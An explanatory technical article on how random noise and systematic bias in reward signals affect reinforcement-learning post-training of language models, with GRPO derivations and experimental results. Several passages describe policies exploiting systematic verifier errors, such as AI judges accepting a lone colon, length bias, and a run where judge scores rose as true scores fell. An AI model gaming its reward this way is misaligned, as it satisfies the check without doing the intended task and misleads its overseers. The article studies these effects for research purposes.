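# Random noise and systematic bias in reward signals under optimization

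## What is the difference between a noisy reward and a biased one?

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, some procedure gives it a score (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers of large language models use this method in post-training, the stage after the initial training on large amounts of text. Their rewards come from people, computer programs and other AI models, all of which make mistakes.

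Errors in a reward can be noise or bias. Noise moves scores up or down regardless of what the response contains, as when a tired rater scores inconsistently. Bias consistently raises or lowers the scores of a recognizable kind of response, such as long responses. The distinction matters because training reinforces whatever scores well. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of faulty checkers and concluded that the structure of errors matters more for training than their rate.

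### How a model learns from rewards

Researchers call the model being trained the policy. Mathematically, the policy is a probability distribution π(y | x) over responses y to a prompt x, and training shifts probability from some responses to others.

Rewards can come from human preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the procedure of that name (RLHF) in three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Second, they ask people to choose the better of two responses to the same prompt, and train a second network, the reward model, on these choices. Third, the language model, now called the policy, responds to more prompts, the reward model scores the responses, and the algorithm uses the scores to update the policy. Many recipes also subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from its starting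 point.

The usual reward model rests on the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that a rater prefers response 1 to response 2 depends on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

Under the formula, a rater has a 50% chance of picking either response when their scores are equal, a 73% chance of picking one that leads by one point, and a 95% chance of picking one that leads by three. The formula therefore allows for some noise, because raters sometimes pick the lower-scoring response. Fitting the reward model means choosing scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. InstructGPT, OpenAI's predecessor to ChatGPT, used about 33,000 prompts for this step, and the reward model had to generalize from those to everything the policy wrote afterwards.

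In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), developers don't need a reward model because a program can check the answer. Lambert gives the example of a prompt that asks for the sum of all primes below 20. The policy reasons in text and puts its final answer in a marked box. A short program then extracts the answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs the function the policy wrote on inputs with known outputs, and typically gives a reward of 1 only if every test passes.

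Essays and advice have no answer key, so developers often prompt a language model to judge them. Lambert reproduces an early example from the chat evaluation MT-Bench, which tells the judge to ignore the length and order of the responses. Its designers evidently expected both to affect the verdict. A more recent variant gives the judge a rubric, a list of explicit criteria to check one at a time, and a formula then combines the results into a single number. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that extending training to open-ended tasks in this way makes it depend strongly on the quality of the judge. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) combines rubric scores with checks by code in one reward, and cites recent technical reports that use both kinds of signal in large-scale training.

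The word verifier covers any procedure that marks a response right or wrong, whether it is a rule, a test suite or a judge.

An algorithm must then turn scores into changes to the policy. A common choice is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt the policy writes a group of G responses, 64 in the original work, and each response competes with the rest of its group. The advantage of response i is its reward minus the group's average m, divided by the group's standard deviation s:

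$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. If one of four responses is right, the rewards 1, 0, 0, 0 become advantages of 1.73 for the right response and −0.58 for each of the others. If all four receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

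### The three parts of an observed reward

Let r\*(x, y) be the true reward, the score that the designer intends response y to have. Outside experiments nobody observes it directly; experimenters stand in for it with a trusted checker, which they call the gold or oracle reward. The reward that the algorithm receives has three parts:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + b(x,y) + \eta$$

If a source could score the same response afresh an unlimited number of times, the average would settle at r\* + b. The systematic error b(x, y) remains in that average, while the random error η is the zero-mean scatter of single scores around it. In *On Training in Imagination*, Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) analyze both errors for agents that practice inside a learned simulation of their environment. They prove that independent zero-mean noise leaves the expected policy update unchanged, whereas systematic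 error can shift that update in a way that more samples do not correct.

With binary rewards, a verifier can either accept a wrong response, which is a false positive, or reject a right one, which is a false negative. The false positive rate is the share of wrong responses that the verifier accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of right responses that it rejects. What counts as an error depends on what the designer intends the reward to measure. Gupta and Joshi point out that rewarding a correct final answer reached through faulty reasoning is a false positive if the reward is meant to reflect valid reasoning, but is not an error if only the answer counts.

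Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, distinguish random from systematic verifier error. Random error is independent of the prompt and the response once the true reward is known. Systematic error is a function of the prompt and the response. For example, the verifier might accept any number close to the right one, or any text that contains a certain keyword. False positive and false negative rates stay constant throughout training under random error, but they can change under systematic error because the policy may learn to produce or avoid whatever triggers it. A rate measured on the starting policy can therefore be out of date some steps later. In the paper's experiments, systematic errors led to anything from a delay to a complete collapse of performance.

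*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) models random noise with a number drawn independently of the question and the output, which decides whether the reward flips. Many documented errors in real verifiers are not independent in this way. A checker that compares strings may reject "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2", and it will do so for every response in that format. Some AI judges accept a response that consists of a single colon. Human labels can show the same pattern. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes shifts in judgment caused by raters' state while labeling. These shifts push preferences in one direction, are concentrated in certain kinds of prompt, and can affect many raters at once if they work under the same conditions. The error rate alone does not distinguish these errors from random ones, and *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) found that errors tied to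 the policy do more harm than independent ones at the same overall noise level.

### Two raters and four responses

In an invented example comparing the two kinds of error, a policy writes four responses to a prompt asking why the sky is blue. Responses A and C are short, while B and D are long. Two raters grade them on a ten-point scale. The erratic rater has no favorites, but each mark scatters around the true score with a standard deviation of 2 points. The length-loving rater has no random error but adds exactly one point to the true score of every long response. For the erratic rater, the figure after ± is the typical error of the average.

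| Response | True score | Erratic rater, 1 rating | Erratic rater, average of 10 | Erratic rater, average of 100 | Length-loving rater, average of 1, 10 or 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (short) | 8.0 | 8.0 ± 2.0 | 8.0 ± 0.6 | 8.0 ± 0.2 | 8.0 |
| B (long) | 7.5 | 7.5 ± 2.0 | 7.5 ± 0.6 | 7.5 ± 0.2 | 8.5 |
| C (short) | 5.0 | 5.0 ± 2.0 | 5.0 ± 0.6 | 5.0 ± 0.2 | 5.0 |
| D (long) | 4.5 | 4.5 ± 2.0 | 4.5 ± 0.6 | 4.5 ± 0.2 | 5.5 |

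With a single rating per response, the erratic rater has a root-mean-square error of 2 points over the four responses, compared with 0.71 for the rater who favors longer ones. But averaging n independent ratings reduces the erratic rater's error to 2/√n, while the other rater's error stays at 0.71. The two errors are equal at eight ratings, and at a hundred the erratic rater's is only 0.2.

The ranking of A and B shows the same thing. If the erratic marks follow a bell curve, single ratings correctly put A above B 57% of the time, averages of ten ratings do so 71% of the time, and averages of a hundred do so 96% of the time. The length-loving rater puts B above A every time, so averaging more ratings does not correct the ranking.

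That reversal changes what the model learns. The GRPO formula gives A, B, C and D advantages of 1.15, 0.82, −0.82 and −1.15 from the true scores, but 0.82, 1.15, −1.15 and −0.82 from the scores of the rater who favors length. Training on the rater's scores therefore reinforces B most, although A is better, and discourages C most, although D is worse.

Developers seldom pay for a hundred ratings of one response, so most of the averaging in training happens across responses. Over thousands of updates, the policy writes many long responses and many short ones. The erratic rater's errors on the long ones largely cancel, but the extra point for length does not, because it has the same sign each time.

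### Constant offsets

A rater's consistent error does no damage if it shifts every score by the same amount. Suppose a third rater adds one point to all four responses. The scores become 9, 8.5, 6 and 5.5, and the group average also rises by one point, so the advantages are the same as those from the true scores. Adding a constant to both scores in the Bradley–Terry formula also has no effect, because the formula depends only on the gap between them.

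The result does not depend on GRPO's groups. Policy-gradient methods in general weight the direction that makes a response more probable, ∇ log π(y | x), by that response's reward. As Lambert explains, an amount c(x) that depends only on the prompt adds nothing to the expected update:

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\, c(x)\, \nabla \log \pi(y\mid x) = c(x)\, \nabla \sum_y \pi(y\mid x) = c(x)\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

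The probabilities of all responses to a prompt sum to one, so no update can raise all of them together. The offset can therefore differ from prompt to prompt without misleading training. A judge can be harsh on chemistry and lenient on history, as long as it applies the same offset to every response to a given question. Variation of b among responses to the same prompt can mislead training. In the example, the length bonus averages half a point over the group, and that average cancels, leaving half a point in favor of each long response and half a point against each short one.

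Two conditions apply. The scale must have room for the offset. On a scale that stops at 10, a generous rater cannot add a full point to a 9.5, so the best responses lose part of their lead. The offset must also apply once per response, because a constant bonus for every step or word rewards length.

The cancellation also shows where random flips of a right-or-wrong score belong. Such flips cannot have mean zero, since a right response can only lose its point and a wrong one can only gain it. With ρ⁺ for the false positive rate and ρ⁻ for the false negative rate, Gupta and Joshi write the expected reward as

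$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\, r^*$$

The ρ⁺ term is the same for every response, so it cancels when responses are compared. The factor in parentheses is Youden's J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, which is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for an uninformative one. With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, wrong responses earn 0.1 on average and right ones earn 0.8, so the gap between them shrinks from 1 to J = 0.7. All wrong responses still earn the same average reward. Independent flips therefore count as random error, even though they shift the average score.

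### Frozen errors

Averaging removes an error only if each score is a fresh draw. Suppose the erratic rater scores response D once and gives it 8.5, which is four points too high. If the training system stores that score and reuses it whenever D comes up, a hundred look-ups will still average 8.5. The error arose by chance, but it is now frozen. It belongs in b(x, y) rather than η because it is the same every time D comes up.

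Frozen errors are common because developers value consistent scores. *What Broke & Why* (2026) lists as a strength of rule-based rewards that a program returns the same score every time. When that score is wrong, the program repeats the mistake every time too. Lambert mentions a common trick of running AI judges at temperature 0, a setting at which a language model always chooses its most probable next word. This reduces the variance of the ratings but does not make the verdict on any given response more accurate. In reward models, errors are frozen earlier, during training. The model is fitted once to data that includes raters' careless choices, and it then gives a response the same score for as long as its weights stay fixed.

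The harm a reward error does depends on whether it recurs when the policy produces the same response or similar ones. Rescoring with a frozen judge can't reveal the error, because the judge gives the same response the same score every time. The error can be found only by comparing the judge's scores with a separate source, such as a second rater or an oracle checker.

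## Why does random noise in rewards mostly slow learning down?

Independent errors make the average training update smaller without changing its direction. The policy moves toward the same responses as it would under a perfect verifier, but more slowly and with more scatter. This holds as long as the verifier is more likely to accept a correct response than an incorrect one.

### The expected update

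Under random flips, a response earns ρ⁺ + J r\* on average, where J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. The expected policy-gradient update for one prompt is therefore

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\big[\rho^+ + J\,r^*(x,y)\big]\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x) = J\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r^*(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$$

The constant ρ⁺ cancels, which leaves the clean gradient times J. If the verifier flips both kinds of verdict at the same rate ε, then J = 1 − 2ε. At a flip rate of 20%, eight of ten verdicts push the policy the right way and two push it the wrong way, so the net push is six tenths of its clean size. At 50% the pushes cancel, and above 50% the net push is in the wrong direction.

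The factor is slightly more complicated for GRPO because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which noise also changes. *Noise-corrected GRPO* proves that the factor is exactly J for Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group's average but skips the division. For GRPO itself, the factor is J σ₀/σ, where σ₀ is the standard deviation of the clean rewards and σ that of the noisy ones. Standard deviations are positive, so the direction still depends on the sign of J. The proof also covers error rates that differ between prompts. Each prompt's contribution then shrinks by its own factor, so prompts with a more reliable verifier count for more.

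The proof uses the long-run average and standard deviation, but real training computes both from a few noisy rewards. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) shows that the factor is exact even in a small group if the noise flips all of the group's rewards together. Such a flip reverses the sign of every advantage, so the expected advantage is 1 − 2ε times the clean one. Flipping each reward separately gives the same expected rewards but not quite the same expected advantages. For example, in a group of four with one right response, that response has a clean advantage of 1.73. With ε = 0.2, its expected advantage is 1.04 if the whole group flips together and 0.99 if the rewards flip separately.

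The same shrinkage appears in supervised learning, where it has been known since Angluin and Laird's work of 1988. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains it for classifiers that learn from randomly flipped labels. A classifier with true error rate R disagrees with the noisy labels at the rate

$$\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,R$$

With 20% of labels flipped, a classifier that is wrong 5% of the time disagrees with 23% of the labels, and one that is wrong 10% of the time disagrees with 26%. The better classifier still scores better, but its lead shrinks from five points to three, so a learner needs more examples to detect it.

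### From one update to a whole training run

Knowing that each step's average direction is correct isn't enough to predict where training ends. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) follows the whole path of training in a simplified model. It sorts all possible responses to a single prompt into right and wrong, and tracks the probability p that the policy gives a wrong one.

The share of responses that earn a reward is q = 1 − ρ⁻ − Jp, and the standard deviation of the rewards is σ = √(q(1 − q)). A right response earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average, which is Jp above the overall average q. A wrong response earns ρ⁺, which is J(1 − p) below it. After GRPO divides by σ, the gap between the expected advantages is

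$$\mathbb{E}[A\mid \text{right}] - \mathbb{E}[A\mid \text{wrong}] = \frac{J}{\sigma}$$

The policy in this model has one adjustable number, z, the log-odds of a wrong response, so p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Averaging the policy gradient over the two classes gives an expected push on z of −p(1 − p) J/σ. A small change in z moves p by p(1 − p) times as much. Multiplying the two, with α for the learning rate and t for the number of training steps, gives the law of motion:

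$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\alpha\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Noise enters only through J/σ, and everything else on the right-hand side is positive or zero. From any starting point strictly between 0 and 1, there are three possible outcomes:

- If J > 0, the share of wrong responses falls toward zero.
- If J = 0, the share has no systematic tendency to change.
- If J < 0, the share rises toward one, because the verifier rewards wrong responses more often than right ones.

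Hence the title of the paper: for any positive J, noise changes the rate of learning but not its fate.

The result depends on three assumptions. The error rates must be the same for all responses in a class, because otherwise a single number p could not describe the policy. The derivation also replaces the group's rewards with their averages, as if groups were infinitely large. With G responses per group, the actual path fluctuates around the predicted one by an amount proportional to 1/√G, which Rad and colleagues compare to genetic drift in a small population. Finally, steps must be small. GRPO usually clips updates, which limits how much one update can change a response's probability, and clipping drops out of the equation only if steps rarely reach that limit.

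The policy must also sometimes produce a right response. At p = 1, the factor (1 − p)² is zero, so the policy learns nothing even with a perfect verifier. Eight wrong responses to such a prompt would all score 0 and cause no update. If the verifier has a false positive rate of 20%, however, about 83% of these groups contain a mixture of rewards, and GRPO reinforces the wrong responses that were scored as right. These updates average to zero over time, but they make training noisier.

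Real responses are more varied than two classes, so Rad and colleagues extend the model to K right and M wrong "reasoning modes", which are recurring ways of solving or failing a problem. The variety multiplies the speed by a factor between 1/K + 1/M and 2, without affecting the sign. In the extended model, the right mode that was most common at the start also crowds out the other right modes when J is positive, though this effect is unrelated to noise.

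### What 20% noise costs

Suppose a verifier has false positive and false negative rates of 0.2, so J = 0.6, and the policy is right half the time. The verifier then rewards half of all answers (q = 0.5), and the standard deviation of the rewards is σ = 0.5, the same as without noise. The advantage gap between right and wrong answers is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, compared with 1/0.5 = 2.0 for a perfect verifier, so the policy improves at 60% of the speed it would without noise.

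The number of extra samples needed depends on how much scatter limits training. If each update averages over so many responses that scatter hardly matters, the policy needs 1/J ≈ 1.7 times as many steps to make the same progress. If scatter dominates, the signal-to-noise ratio is the better measure. In the example, every advantage is still +1 or −1, so each response pushes the policy as hard as before, but the average push is only 0.6 times as large. Because scatter shrinks only with the square root of the number of responses, restoring the original signal-to-noise ratio takes (2.0/1.2)² = 1/J² ≈ 2.8 times as many responses.

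| Flip rate ε | J | Extra steps if scatter is negligible (1/J) | Extra samples for the same signal-to-noise ratio (1/J²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9 | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 0.6 | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 0.4 | 2.5 times | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 0.2 | 5 times | 25 times |
| 45% | 0.1 | 10 times | 100 times |

The slowdown is modest up to about 20% noise and then increases steeply. A developer could raise the learning rate to compensate for the smaller average update, but that would also amplify the scatter in the updates.

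The 1/J² column assumes that noise leaves the variance of a single response's contribution unchanged. This is nearly true at p = 0.5, but less so on prompts that the policy almost always gets right or wrong, where even a perfect verifier would produce few updates. Formal results give the same scaling. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, analyze Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run value of each action, using rewards corrected for known error rates. They prove that noise multiplies the number of samples needed by a factor of at most order 1/J². Diochnos presents a bound for classifiers that also grows as 1/(1 − 2ε)², because the number of examples needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of that difference.

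### Why the last errors take longest

Rad and colleagues estimate that training with a verifier with J = 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as training with a noiseless one. For symmetric flips, this estimate is exact at p = 0.5 but becomes too low as the policy improves, because σ also changes.

Without noise, nearly all rewards in a group are 1 once the policy is nearly always right. The standard deviation is then small, and dividing by it magnifies the few remaining differences. False negatives weaken this effect by giving some right responses a reward of 0, which keeps the standard deviation larger. When the policy is right 99% of the time, the advantage gap is about 10 with a perfect verifier but only 1.5 with 20% flips. In a numerical solution of the law of motion with 20% flips, the policy takes 1.9 times as many steps as it would without noise to go from 50% to 90% right, and 3.8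 times as many to go from 50% to 99%.

In the long run, the share of wrong responses falls as 1/t² under a perfect verifier, but only as 1/t if the verifier gives any false negatives. With false positives alone, the share still falls as 1/t², though with a larger constant, because false positives don't affect the rewards of right responses.

The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of a language model, reports a similar problem in practice. It notes that a coarse verifier can be useful while a model is weak, but that small verifier errors can dominate the remaining signal near the ceiling of a benchmark. It adds that learning then often plateaus, and that more training steps alone are an inefficient remedy. Some of the errors it lists, such as incomplete code tests, are systematic, so random noise may not be the whole explanation.

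### A test on Python problems

Rad and colleagues tested their predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to write Python programs. They used 10,239 training problems and 594 validation problems, and treated the result of each problem's unit tests as the true reward. They then flipped that result at random, with chosen false positive and false negative rates. Training used GRPO with eight responses per prompt and no penalty for moving away from the starting policy. They ran each setting for 1,410 steps, or two passes through the data, and repeated it five times. The table gives the average share of validation problems the trained model solved on the first attempt. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8%.

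| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The model improved at every positive J, hardly changed when J was zero, and lost almost all of its ability when J was −0.1. It improved even with a verifier that rejected 70% of correct programs.

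The experiment gives less support to the claim that noise doesn't change the final accuracy. All runs stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisy ones were still behind. Those runs may have been approaching the same accuracy more slowly, or they may have been approaching a lower limit. Rad and colleagues leave open whether the noisy runs would have caught up with more training.

The two runs with J = 0.3 also differ, so J alone does not explain the results. The advantage gap explains the difference better than the long-run rates of decline, to which Rad and colleagues connect it. Those rates favor the verifier with no false negatives, but that verifier did worse. On a prompt that the policy gets right 12.8% of the time, the gap is 1.6 when all the errors are false negatives and 0.7 when they are all false positives. A weak policy learns more from a few rewards that are all correct than from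 many that are mostly incorrect. However, the figure of 1.6 somewhat overstates how much the policy learns, because most groups of eight would contain no reward and so produce no learning.

The collapse at J = −0.1 was much faster than expected for such a small negative value. One possible reason, according to Rad and colleagues, is that a failing model may write longer responses. The training software gave zero reward to any response over the length limit, so longer responses would add false negatives and lower J further.

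### When noise does change the endpoint

The usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies. With a KL penalty, training settles where the push from the reward balances the pull from the penalty. If β is the weight of the penalty and p₀ the starting share of wrong responses, the balance in the two-class model is

$$\alpha\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p(1-p) = \beta\left[\ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} - \ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right]$$

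Noise weakens the left side but not the right, so the policy stops closer to where it began. If the policy starts at 50% correct and α is ten times β, training settles at about 93% correct with a perfect verifier and about 85% when J = 0.6. Further training does not close this gap. Developers could restore the 93% by cutting the penalty to about 36% of its original weight, or by adjusting the rewards for known error rates. The penalty does prevent complete collapse when J is negative.

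*Noise-corrected GRPO* reaches the same conclusion with a different model of the updates. Under a fixed KL penalty, final accuracy is strictly lower with noisy rewards than with clean ones, though still higher than the starting policy's. The claim that noise only slows learning therefore applies to training without such a penalty and with enough steps. With a fixed number of steps, slower learning also lowers final accuracy.

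When steps are large, clipping treats positive and negative advantages differently, so a flipped reward does not simply reverse the update it would have caused. Plesner and colleagues warn that simple scaling arguments therefore fail. Training can also be unstable even when J is positive. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, although J = 0.4 predicts only slower learning.

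The most important limit is the assumption that error rates do not depend on the response. Egashira and colleagues point out that earlier conclusions that verifier errors have mild effects, including those of Rad and colleagues, largely depend on this assumption. Suppose the policy's wrong responses take 50 equally common forms, and the verifier always accepts one of them and always rejects the rest. It also rejects 10% of right responses at random. The false positive rate is 2%, so J = 0.88 and the theory predicts nearly normal learning. But the accepted wrong form earns an average reward of 1, while right responses earn 0.9. Training therefore favors that form, and as it displaces the other wrong responses, the false positive rate climbs toward 100% and J falls toward −0.1, even though the verifier has not changed.

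## How much random noise can training tolerate in practice?

In most experiments with capable models, randomly reversing 20% or 30% of right-or-wrong rewards lowers accuracy by a few points at most. The drop becomes large at about 40%, and training fails at 50%. Some small models have lost much more, up to 31 points. Wrong answers in the answer key harm training in a different way than random flips do.

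### Flipping all the rewards for a question

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open general-purpose model, on 57,000 math problems. The model wrote four responses to each problem, and a program gave a reward of 1 to each response whose final answer matched the key. For each problem, the researchers then reversed all four rewards with a chosen probability. They used PPO, which is older than GRPO and compares each reward with the prediction of a second network, the critic. They applied no KL penalty.

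Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, started at about 5%. It peaked at 75.85% with clean rewards and at 72.02% with rewards flipped on 40% of questions. Lower flip rates made little difference to accuracy or speed, but training collapsed at a flip rate of 50%.

The loss at 40% is smaller than the theory suggests. With J = 0.2, the policy should need at least five times as many steps, yet the noisy run leveled off within the same 150 steps. Lv and colleagues suggest that responses with wrong answers often contain useful reasoning, so reinforcing them does little harm. To test this, they rewarded the policy for using any of 40 stock phrases, such as "First, I need to", and ignored its answers. Accuracy peaked at 70.21%, then fell as the model rechecked its work until it ran out of space.

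Most of the rise from 5% to 70% therefore requires no information about which answers are correct, so a high score under noise does not prove that the policy learned from that information. In this setup, the control run with purely random flips (50%) did not produce the gain, so the small signal left at 40% evidently mattered.

Qwen2.5-3B tolerated noise about as well as the 7B model. Llama-3.1-8B, the model that collapsed at a 30% flip rate, did worse than the Qwen models even with clean rewards.

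Lv and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on open-ended requests, using reward models of different accuracy. A reward model that matched human choices 85% of the time gave a net win rate only 4% higher than one that matched them 75% of the time. A reward model with 65% accuracy produced a clearly worse policy. Because a reward model makes the same error each time it scores the same response, the comparison does not isolate the effect of random noise.

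### Flipping groups or single responses

Plesner and colleagues tested whether it matters how errors are spread over a group. They used GRPO to train two models on 374 basic Python problems from MBPP and evaluated them on 90 others. For each problem, the model wrote a group of 16 programs, and each program's reward was the share of the problem's three unit tests it passed. The researchers drew new errors each time a problem came up instead of reusing the old ones.

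The table compares four kinds of error, each at a rate of 10%. It gives the average score at the end of training, measured with the true test results. Before training, Qwen3 8B scored 0.487 and GLM4 9B scored 0.609.

| What each error reverses | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean rewards) | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| One test result of one program | 0.852 | 0.864 |
| All test results of one program | 0.863 | 0.835 |
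| One test's results for the whole group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All test results for the whole group | 0.883 | 0.895 |

Errors shared by the whole group did less harm than errors in single programs. Part of the reason is algebraic. Reversing the whole group replaces every reward r with 1 − r. The group's average changes from m to 1 − m, and its standard deviation s stays the same, so each advantage becomes

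$$A_i' = \frac{(1-r_i)-(1-m)}{s} = -\frac{r_i-m}{s} = -A_i$$

At a 10% error rate, 80% of the clean signal therefore remains on average.

Reversing the results of individual programs also creates updates where there should be none. If the policy has mastered a problem and all 16 programs pass, their rewards are equal and the group produces no update. The same is true if noise reverses the whole group. But if noise reverses just one program's results, that program gets a reward of 0 while the other fifteen get 1, so its advantage is −3.87 even though it is correct. At a 10% error rate, about 81% of such groups contain at least one error. The resulting updates average out over time, but they add scatter and become more common as the policy masters more problems.

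This calculation fits the results, but most of the noisy settings in the table had only one or two runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Lv and colleagues expected the opposite. They flipped whole questions because they thought flipping single responses would only make correct rewards sparser and slow learning. The choice of algorithm may explain the disagreement, since GRPO magnifies a lone error when it divides by the group's standard deviation, and PPO, which uses a critic, does not do this division.

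For Qwen3 8B, Plesner and colleagues also varied the rate of whole-group flips. Each score below averages two evaluations late in training.

| Flip rate | Runs | Score | Difference from clean, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 0.890 | | |
| 5% | 3 | 0.882 | −0.8 | −4.3 to +2.7 |
| 10% | 6 | 0.884 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.884 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
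| 30% | 4 | 0.870 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 4 | 0.806 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |
| 50% | 4 | 0.355 | −53.5 | −107.3 to +0.3 |

At 20% noise, the estimated loss is under one point, but the interval includes losses of nearly three points. The interval at 50% extends beyond the range of possible scores because the four runs had such different final scores. All the intervals describe variation between training runs on the same 90 problems, and don't include the additional uncertainty about how the models would do on new problems.

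Noise never affected the score for a response without a proper code block, which was always −0.25. Early responses often hit the length limit before reaching any code, so some of the improvement from 0.487 may come from learning to finish in the right format.

Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with a language model judge that predicted their results. Training with a 30-billion-parameter judge reached a best score of 0.871, compared with 0.704 for a 4-billion-parameter one. In the run with the smaller judge, the judge's scores kept rising while the true score fell. There was only one run per judge, but this pattern differs from the slower learning expected from random flips.

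### Larger losses in small models

*Noise-corrected GRPO* reports much larger losses. Five small models trained on math problems with Dr. GRPO, and each response's reward had an independent chance of being flipped. Two of the models trained on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and three on the harder MATH set. The table shows how many points of accuracy they lost when the algorithm did not correct for the noise. In each row, the false negative rate is 10 points higher than the false positive rate.

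| J | Qwen3-0.6B (GSM8K) | Llama-3.2-1B (GSM8K) | Qwen3-1.7B (MATH) | Llama-3.2-3B (MATH) | Qwen3-4B (MATH) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.2 | 5.6 | – | – | – |
| 0.7 | 4.9 | 5.9 | 9.2 | 1.8 | 12.8 |
| 0.5 | 8.4 | 12.7 | – | – | – |
| 0.3 | 12.1 | 15.5 | 14.7 | 0.2 | 27.4 |
| 0.1 | 26.0 | 30.7 | – | – | – |

The training setup may account for part of these losses. The runs lasted a fixed ten passes through the data, with only five responses per group and with clipping removed. They also used a KL penalty, which lowers the endpoint under noise.

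In a 50-step test with Llama-3.2-1B, restoring the standard clipping limits raised accuracy under noise by 5.7 to 6.8 points, depending on the noise level. Gupta and Joshi conclude that some of the reported accuracy loss may come from the setup. But the test included no run with clean rewards, and the standard limits might have raised accuracy there too. Chance also affects the results, since each comes from a single seed. For example, Llama-3.2-3B lost less accuracy at J = 0.3 than at J = 0.7, even though J = 0.3 is noisier.

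### Wrong answers in the key

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that this kind of training does not tolerate noise. They trained the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO. They replaced correct answers in the answer key with wrong answers that the model itself had produced, rather than flipping rewards.

Average accuracy across the math benchmarks fell at every noise rate tested, by 1.5 points with 10% of the answers replaced and by 9.8 points with all of them replaced. The model trained with an entirely wrong answer key did no better than one rewarded just for putting an answer in a box. It still beat the untrained model on the first attempt, but it solved fewer problems than the untrained model when both had several attempts at each.

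Zhu and Kang's data came from an earlier experiment by Shao and colleagues, in which training on answers that were all supposed to be wrong brought accuracy on MATH-500 within five points of training on clean data. Zhu and Kang rechecked the answers using GPT-5 Pro, an equivalence checker and manual inspection, and removed 16.4% of the data because those answers were actually right. In some cases the answer key listed only one of several valid answers, and in others the original checker had missed that two expressions were equal. The earlier result therefore overstated how well a model can learn from wrong answers.

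Unlike random flips, a wrong answer key causes the same error every time. Suppose the right answer to a problem is 24, the key lists 18, and the policy answers 24 in eight of 16 responses and 18 in six. The responses with 18 receive an advantage of 1.29, and all the others, including the correct ones, receive −0.77. For this problem the false negative rate is 100% and the false positive rate is 75%, so J = −0.75. The next pass through the data pushes the policy toward 18 again.

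If 30% of the problems had keys like this and the rest were correct, J would average about 0.48 over the dataset, compared with 0.4 for random flips at a rate of 30%. Despite the lower J, the reward under random flips still favors the right answer to every problem on average, whereas the wrong keys make it consistently favor a wrong answer on 30% of the problems. This also explains why accuracy falls differently in the two cases. Random flips weaken the signal on every problem, and at a rate of 50% no signal is left. When half the keys are wrong, the other half of the problems still give a perfect signal, so accuracy declines gradually, without a sudden failure at 50%.

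The source of the wrong answers matters too. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) distinguishes active wrong labels, which the policy sometimes produces, from inactive ones, which it never does. An inactive label gives every response a reward of 0, so the model learns nothing from the problem, while an active label reinforces the error. Answers drawn from the model's own mistakes are active because the model already produces them. In Zhu and Kang's experiment, the model earned 149% more reward on average from the wrong answer key than from the correct one, and its responses became less varied. They call this a confirmation bias loop.

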